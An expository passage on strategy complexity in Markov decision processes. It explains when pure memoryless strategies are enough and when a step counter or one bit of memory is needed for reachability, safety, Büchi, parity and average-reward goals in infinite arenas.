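We can also avoid the trap when constructing the strategy by choosing, among the actions that attain the maximum, one that has a positive probability of bringing the player closer to the goal. Distance here is the smallest number of steps to the goal using only maximising actions. With probability 1, the play then reaches either the goal or a state of value 0. Since maximising actions keep the expected value constant, the probability of reaching the goal equals the value.

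### When memoryless strategies are not enough

A player may want a pure memoryless strategy even when a better strategy exists, for example because the memoryless one is easier to build. Finding the best pure memoryless strategy can be much harder than finding one that is optimal among all strategies.

Suppose an arena without chance has $n$ states, each with its own colour, and the player wants to see every colour infinitely often. A player with memory can do this whenever every state is reachable from every other, which is easy to check. Choosing each move at random also works in that case. A pure memoryless strategy eventually repeats a cycle that visits no state twice, so it wins only if the cycle passes through all $n$ states. Deciding whether a graph has such a cycle is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-complete.

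The problem is hard even with only two expected rewards. Suppose a player passes through $n$ states in a row and, in the $i$-th, adds a given whole number $x_i$ to either the first or the second total. The player wants each expected total to be at least half the sum of all the numbers. A pure strategy must therefore split the numbers into two groups with equal sums, and deciding whether such a split exists is NP-complete. Memory does not help a pure strategy here, because the transitions are deterministic and each state occurs only once. Tossing a fair coin in every state achieves both expected totals without any search.

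For discounted rewards, each additional requirement on an expected reward adds one constraint to the dual program, so a vertex can have one more positive variable than there are states. When it does, the player randomises between two actions in some state. Suppose a single state has loops $a$ and $b$, the discount factor is $1/2$, and each loop must have an expected discounted count of at least 1. The two pure memoryless strategies give $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, so neither meets both requirements. Tossing a fair coin at every visit gives $(1,1)$, as does taking $a$ once and $b$ from then on.

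Requiring one action per state turns a linear program into a search over combinations of actions. Any one combination is easy to check by solving linear equations for its payoffs, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find a suitable combination in every arena unless P equals NP. When pure memoryless strategies suffice, this search is unnecessary, because the linear program over all strategies has an optimal vertex with one action per state.

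## Arenas with infinitely many states or actions

A player in an arena with infinitely many states may have no optimal strategy, like the earlier player who could stop at any stage $n$ for a payoff of $1-1/n$. Suppose the player in state $n$ can either stop and win with probability $1-1/n$ or move on to state $n+1$. The value is 1 in every state, but no strategy attains it. In a finite arena, by contrast, a player who wants to reach a target always has an optimal pure memoryless strategy.

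Infinitely many actions can have the same effect with only three states. Suppose the player repeatedly chooses a number $x$ between 0 and $1/2$. This leads to the goal with probability $x$ and to a trap with probability $x^2$, and otherwise the player chooses again. Always choosing the same $x>0$ wins with probability

$$\frac{x}{x+x^2}=\frac1{1+x},$$

which tends to 1 as $x$ tends to 0. No strategy attains 1, because the first positive choice already risks the trap and choosing 0 for ever never reaches the goal.

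The player can still look for an $\varepsilon$-optimal strategy, one whose expected payoff is within $\varepsilon$ of the value. Both examples have pure memoryless ones: stop in every state $n\ge1/\varepsilon$, or always choose $x=\varepsilon$. So the lack of an optimal strategy does not by itself make memory necessary. For each goal, we must now ask whether $\varepsilon$-optimal strategies can be memoryless and, if an optimal strategy exists, whether it can be memoryless too. The answers may depend on whether the arena is finitely branching, meaning that each state has only finitely many possible successors.

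### Discounted and non-negative rewards

For discounted reward, the contraction proof also works with countably many states if the rewards are bounded. If each state has finitely many actions, some action attains the maximum in the optimality equation, and picking such an action in each state gives an optimal pure memoryless strategy. With infinitely many actions, the supremum may not be attained, but the player can always pick an action within $\varepsilon(1-d)$ of it. Doing so in each state gives a pure memoryless strategy whose total discounted loss is at most $\varepsilon(1-d)(1+d+d^2+\ldots)=\varepsilon$.

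The main result for undiscounted, non-negative rewards is from Ornstein's *On the existence of stationary optimal strategies* (1969). If there are countably many states and all values are finite, for every $\varepsilon>0$ some pure memoryless strategy earns at least $(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{val}(s)$ from every state $s$.

The error has to be a proportion of the value. Suppose that in state $n$ a player can stop for a reward of $2^n-1$, or gamble, which leads to state $n+1$ with probability $1/2$ and otherwise ends the play with nothing. Gambling $k$ times and then stopping earns

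$$2^{-k}\,(2^{n+k}-1)=2^n-2^{-k}$$

on average, so the value is $2^n$. A pure memoryless player who stops in state $m$ earns 1 less than the value when play starts in $m$, and one who never stops earns 0. No pure memoryless strategy is therefore within $1/2$ of the value from every state. A player who counts steps can stop after $k$ gambles wherever play started, and loses only $2^{-k}$. Dice also work: stopping with probability $\varepsilon$ in every state loses less than $2\varepsilon$.

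Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2020), in *How to Play in Infinite MDPs*, explain Ornstein's proof for the goal of reaching a target. First fix one starting state and take any strategy that nearly attains the value. Almost all of its success comes within the first $n$ steps, for some $n$. If the arena is finitely branching, these steps involve only finitely many states, and a finite arena has an optimal pure memoryless strategy. (A state with infinitely many options can be turned into a chain of states, each offering one option or the next state in the chain.)

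This gives a separate strategy for each starting state. To combine them, Ornstein lists the states as $s_1,s_2,\ldots$ and fixes actions in rounds. In round $i$ he takes a pure memoryless strategy $\sigma$ that is within $\varepsilon_i^2$ of the value from $s_i$, and fixes its actions only in states where $\sigma$ is within $\varepsilon_i$ of the value. From $s_i$, the play leaves this set with probability at most $\varepsilon_i$, because $\sigma$ loses at least $\varepsilon_i$ when the play leaves and its total loss is at most $\varepsilon_i^2$. Fixing these actions lowers the value of each other state by at most $\varepsilon_i$, since a player who enters the set can follow $\sigma$ from there. With $\varepsilon_i=\varepsilon\,2^{-i-1}$, these losses total less than $\varepsilon$.

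The near-optimal strategies also yield optimal ones from states where the player can reach the target with probability 1. If the arena is restricted to these states and the actions that never leave them, some pure memoryless strategy wins with probability at least $1/2$ from every remaining state. By Lévy's zero-one law, the chance of winning from the current state under this strategy tends to 0 on almost every losing play. But this chance is always at least $1/2$, so losing plays have probability 0.

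With uncountably many states, strategies must be measurable for probabilities to be well defined, and *Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* recalls that a single near-optimal memoryless strategy for all starting states may not exist. Results for such arenas are often weaker. Peerzada (2024), in *Positive Dynamic Programming A Critique*, reviews a theorem of Blackwell for bounded values, which guarantees a memoryless strategy that is near-optimal only almost surely with respect to a given distribution over starting states. Dubins, Maitra and Sudderth, in *Invariant Gambling Problems and Markov Decision Processes*, prove a result of this kind for gamblers with non-negative utility who may stop at any time.

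### Average reward

More guarantees fail for long-run averages, where an optimal strategy can exist even though no pure memoryless strategy is optimal. Suppose that in state $i$ the player can stay for a reward of $1-1/i$ or move to state $i+1$ for a reward of 0. A pure memoryless player either stays in some state $i$ forever and averages $1-1/i$, or keeps moving and averages 0. A player who stays $i$ times in each state $i$ before moving averages 1, because moves become rarer and the reward for staying approaches 1. Mayr and Munday (2022), in *Strategy Complexity of Point Payoff, Mean Payoff and Total Payoff Objectives in Countable MDPs*, adapt an example from Puterman's textbook that shows the same thing.

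Even near-optimal strategies can need memory. Suppose that in state $s$ the player picks a whole number $i\ge1$. With probability $2^{-i}$ the play falls into a trap that pays 0 for ever, and otherwise it returns to $s$ with a reward of 1. A memoryless player runs the same positive risk at every visit and so ends up in the trap with probability 1, even when randomising. Finite memory doesn't help, because one of the finitely many memory states carries the smallest risk, and that risk is still positive. A player who picks $n+k$ on the $n$-th visit falls into the trap with probability at most

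$$2^{-(k+1)}+2^{-(k+2)}+\ldots=2^{-k},$$

and so has an expected average of at least $1-2^{-k}$. Mayr and Munday cite a counterexample by Ross (1983) in which no memoryless strategy, pure or randomised, is near-optimal for average reward.

The upper and lower averages can also differ in an infinite arena, whereas in a finite arena they agree with probability 1 under any pure memoryless strategy. For example, in an infinite chain of states without choices, where step $n$ has reward $(-1)^n2^n$, the lower average is $-\infty$ and the upper average is $+\infty$.

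### Safety, recurrence and parity

The arena with the trap also explains much of what happens for winning conditions. If the player only wants to avoid the trap, the value is 1, finite memory wins with probability 0, and a step counter gives near-optimal strategies. (A step counter is the unlimited clock from earlier, and gambling theorists call strategies that use only this clock and the current state Markov strategies.)

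Suppose instead that the trap is a bad state that leads back to $s$, and the player has the co-Büchi goal of visiting the bad state only finitely often. Picking $i$ on the $i$-th visit to $s$ gives one expected visit to the bad state in total, so the player wins with probability 1. With finite memory, the player visits the bad state infinitely often with probability 1. In this case an optimal strategy exists, but it needs infinite memory.

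Both arguments depend on infinite branching. We can replace the single choice of $i$ with a sequence of states $s_0,s_1,s_2,\ldots$, where the player in $s_i$ either moves to $s_{i+1}$ or takes an exit that fails with probability $2^{-i}$ and otherwise leads back to $s_0$. Each state then has only two options, and the pure memoryless strategy of always moving from $s_i$ to $s_{i+1}$ avoids every trap and bad state.

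A player who wants to return to $s_0$ infinitely often has a Büchi goal, which requires infinitely many visits to a given set of states. Climbing for ever does not achieve this goal. If failure means falling into the trap, the player has to climb higher before each exit to keep the total risk small, and a player with finite memory again wins with probability 0.

For Büchi goals, a player can also be too cautious. In the arena with actions $x$ between 0 and $1/2$, suppose the goal state leads back to the choice and the player wants to visit the goal infinitely often. Any constant $x>0$ leads to the trap with probability 1. Choosing $1/n^2$ at step $n$ makes the risk small, but the player visits the goal only finitely often. Choosing $1/(n+k)$ works because the chances of reaching the goal have a divergent sum, $\sum1/(n+k)$, while the total risk of the trap, $\sum1/(n+k)^2$, is below $1/k$.

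*Strategy Complexity of Parity Objectives in Countable MDPs* (Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues, 2020) completes a classification of how much memory parity goals need in arenas with countably many states. In the table, the highest recurring priority must be even, "none" means pure memoryless strategies are enough, and "counter" means a step counter.

| Goal | Near-optimal, finite branching | Near-optimal, infinite branching | Optimal if one exists, finite branching | Optimal if one exists, infinite branching |
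|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | None | None | None | None |
| Safety | None | Counter | None | None |
| Co-Büchi | None | Counter | None | Counter |
| Büchi | Counter and one bit | Counter and one bit | None | None |
| Parity with priorities 0, 1, 2 | Counter and one bit | Counter and one bit | None | Counter |
| General parity | Counter and one bit | Counter and one bit | Counter and one bit | Counter and one bit |

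Randomisation does not reduce any of these requirements. For optimal strategies, a single strategy of the stated kind works from every state that has an optimal strategy.

A near-optimal strategy for a Büchi goal can need more memory than an optimal one. An optimal strategy never takes an action that lowers the value. When no optimal strategy exists, the player may have to take such actions infinitely often, and must make the losses in value smaller and smaller to keep their sum below $\varepsilon$.

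The co-Büchi entries for finite branching are not easy to prove, because a player who always minimises the chance of seeing another bad state can play suboptimally. Suppose attempt $k$ reaches a safe state with probability $2^{-k}$ and otherwise passes through a bad state. After a failure, the player can make attempt $k+1$, or go back to attempt 1 by passing through another bad state. This player never goes back, and wins with probability about 0.71. A player who always goes back wins with probability 1, since attempt 1 succeeds with probability $1/2$ each time.

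In *How to Play in Infinite MDPs*, Kiefer and colleagues combine two pure memoryless strategies to solve this problem when the player can win with probability 1. Let the safety level of a state be the best probability of never seeing a bad state from there on. In states with level at least $1/3$, the player plays as safely as possible. Elsewhere, the player heads for a state with level at least $2/3$. From such a state, the level stays at $1/3$ or above for ever with probability at least

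$$\frac{2/3-1/3}{1-1/3}=\frac12.$$

Each arrival at level $2/3$ therefore gives a new chance of at least $1/2$ of avoiding bad states from then on, and with probability 1, one of these chances succeeds.

### Why a step counter is not enough for Büchi goals

In 1979 Hill asked whether a step counter is always enough for near-optimal play with a Büchi goal. He proved that it is when the player has choices in only finitely many states, and returned to the general question in *Goal problems in gambling theory* (1999). In *Büchi Objectives in Countable MDPs* (2019), Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues showed that a step counter is not always enough, by giving an arena where the value is 1 but every strategy based on a step counter wins with probability 0.

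Play goes through stages $n=1,2,3,\ldots$. At stage $n$ the player enters a tree of height $n$ with probability $1/n$, and otherwise skips to the next stage. A tree of height 0 is a single goal state. A taller tree contains up to two offers in sequence, each appearing with probability 0.7. The player can decline an offer and move on. Accepting it loses the game with probability $1/(n^2+1)$ and otherwise leads into a tree one level shorter. After finishing the shorter tree, the player continues where they left off. No state recurs, but the current state does not show whether the player has already visited a goal in this tree.

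One bit of memory is enough to record that. The player accepts every offer until reaching a goal, then declines every offer until the next stage. Kiefer and colleagues show that this strategy reaches a goal in each tree with probability at least $1-(3/7)^2\approx0.82$, ignoring accidents, and accepts at most $n$ offers on average. A player who always accepts takes $1.4+1.4^2+\ldots+1.4^n$ offers on average. The table gives the expected number of accidents in a tree, counted as if play continued after each one.

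| Height of the tree | Always accept | Stop after the first goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | At most 0.10 |
| 20 | 7.3 | At most 0.05 |
| 30 | 94 | At most 0.03 |

With one bit, the player reaches goals in infinitely many trees with probability 1, because $\sum0.82/n$ diverges. The expected number of accidents at stage $n$ is at most

$$\frac1n\cdot n\cdot\frac1{n^2+1}<\frac1{n^2}.$$

If the player declines everything in the first $k$ stages, the total risk is therefore below $1/k$. With $k=100$, the player wins with probability above 0.99.

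A memoryless player could accept fewer offers, say each with probability $5/7$, so that each tree leads to one shorter tree on average. By the theory of branching processes, they rarely reach the bottom of a tall tree, and when they do, they typically accept on the order of $n^2$ offers in that tree, so the chance of an accident is substantial. With a lower acceptance probability, the chance of reaching a goal shrinks exponentially with the height, and with a higher one, the number of risks grows exponentially.

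Kiefer and colleagues turn this trade-off into an inequality that holds for all memoryless strategies, including randomised ones. Let $t_n$ be the probability of reaching a goal without an accident in the tree of height $n$, and $d_n$ the probability of an accident there. Then

$$d_n\ge0.008\,t_n.$$

The player can avoid accidents forever with positive probability only if $\sum d_n/n$ is finite. But then $\sum t_n/n$ is finite too, so with probability 1 the player reaches goals in only finitely many trees without an accident. Every memoryless strategy therefore wins with probability 0.

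Kiefer and colleagues also make a step counter useless by lengthening some paths so that all routes from the start to a given state take the same number of steps. The state then determines the step number.

A fair coin toss between this arena and the ladder gives a single arena with value 1 where neither finite memory nor a step counter is enough on its own. Each wins with probability at most $1/2$. (Kiefer and colleagues give the probability as 0, but the one-bit strategy still wins in the trees and a step counter still works on the ladder.)

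A step counter and one bit are together always enough for near-optimal play. If we add the step number to the state, no state recurs. We can then divide the states into rings around the start, so that a play that has gone far enough out is unlikely to return to an inner ring. In each ring the player aims to visit one goal, and accepts smaller losses of value in rings further out. The bit records whether the player has already visited a goal in the current ring. Without it, a player who stays in a ring for a long time might keep accepting losses to reach goals that are no longer needed.

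Kiefer and colleagues proved in 2020 that one bit is enough for general parity conditions with any number of priorities. They fix the player's choices region by region so that, with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, the play never switches from one winning priority to another. The player therefore needs no extra bits to remember which even priority to aim for.

### Transience

In the arena with the trap, the player needs memory because the play keeps returning to the same state and each visit must be safer than the last. In *Transience in Countable MDPs* (2020), Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues study universally transient arenas, where under every strategy the play visits each state only finitely often with probability 1. Arenas without cycles have this property, and so do some with cycles. For example, a gambler who bets one unit at a time and restarts after ruin returns to each level of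 wealth only finitely often if the chance of winning a bet exceeds $1/2$.

In a universally transient arena, each state $s$ has a finite bound $R(s)$ on the expected number of visits, whatever the player does. For a safety goal, the player can therefore fix an acceptable loss for each state in advance. If the states are $s_1,s_2,\ldots$, the player picks an action in $s_i$ that lowers the value by at most

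$$\frac{\varepsilon}{2^i\,R(s_i)}.$$

The expected total loss is at most $\varepsilon$, so a pure memoryless strategy is near-optimal even with infinite branching. The same holds for co-Büchi goals. If an optimal strategy exists for parity with priorities 0, 1 and 2, then a pure memoryless optimal strategy exists too. Near-optimal play for a Büchi goal no longer needs the step counter, but it still needs the bit, because the arena with the trees has no cycles.

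Transience can also be the player's goal. It is impossible in a finite arena, since some state must recur. Kiefer and colleagues prove that in a countable arena, near-optimal strategies can always be pure and memoryless, even with infinite branching, and so can optimal strategies where they exist.

Their proof turns the goal into a cost. They start from a nearly optimal one-bit strategy that visits each state $s_i$ from which it can still succeed only $R_i$ times on average, with $R_i$ finite. They charge $2^{-i}/R_i$ for every visit to $s_i$, so the expected total of these charges is at most 1. They also add a large charge for entering a state from which the one-bit strategy has no chance of success. After a reduction to finite branching, some pure memoryless strategy minimises the expected cost. Visiting a state infinitely often would cost an infinite amount, so this memoryless strategy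 does so with probability 0 unless the play enters a state from which the one-bit strategy has no chance. The large charge makes entering such a state unlikely.

### Rewards, averages and totals

Mayr and Munday study three goals for a player who collects rewards in a countable arena. The player maximises the probability that the lower limit of the individual rewards, the running averages or the running totals is at least 0. A reward counter stores the running total.

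| Lower limit of | Finite branching | Infinite branching |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | No memory | Step counter |
| Running totals | Reward counter | Step counter and reward counter |
| Running averages | Step counter and reward counter | Step counter and reward counter |

The same memory is enough for near-optimal strategies and for optimal ones, where they exist, and randomisation does not help. If the rewards are whole numbers, the first row is a co-Büchi goal, because the player has to avoid negative rewards from some point on. With fractions the goal is more general, since the rewards $-1/2,-1/3,-1/4,\ldots$ are all negative but have a lower limit of 0.

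We can derive the other rows from the first. If each state records the running total, we can treat that total as the reward of the current step. This turns a goal about totals into a goal about individual rewards, but the strategy then uses a reward counter. For averages, the state must also record the step number, because the average is the total divided by the number of steps. With infinite branching, the first row already requires a step counter, so strategies for totals need both a step counter and a reward counter.

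For averages, Mayr and Munday show that neither counter alone is enough, even with any finite amount of extra memory. In their examples, the player has to balance several risks, and the right balance depends on both the total so far and the time. The result still holds if every state has at most two successors and every reward is $-1$, 0 or 1.
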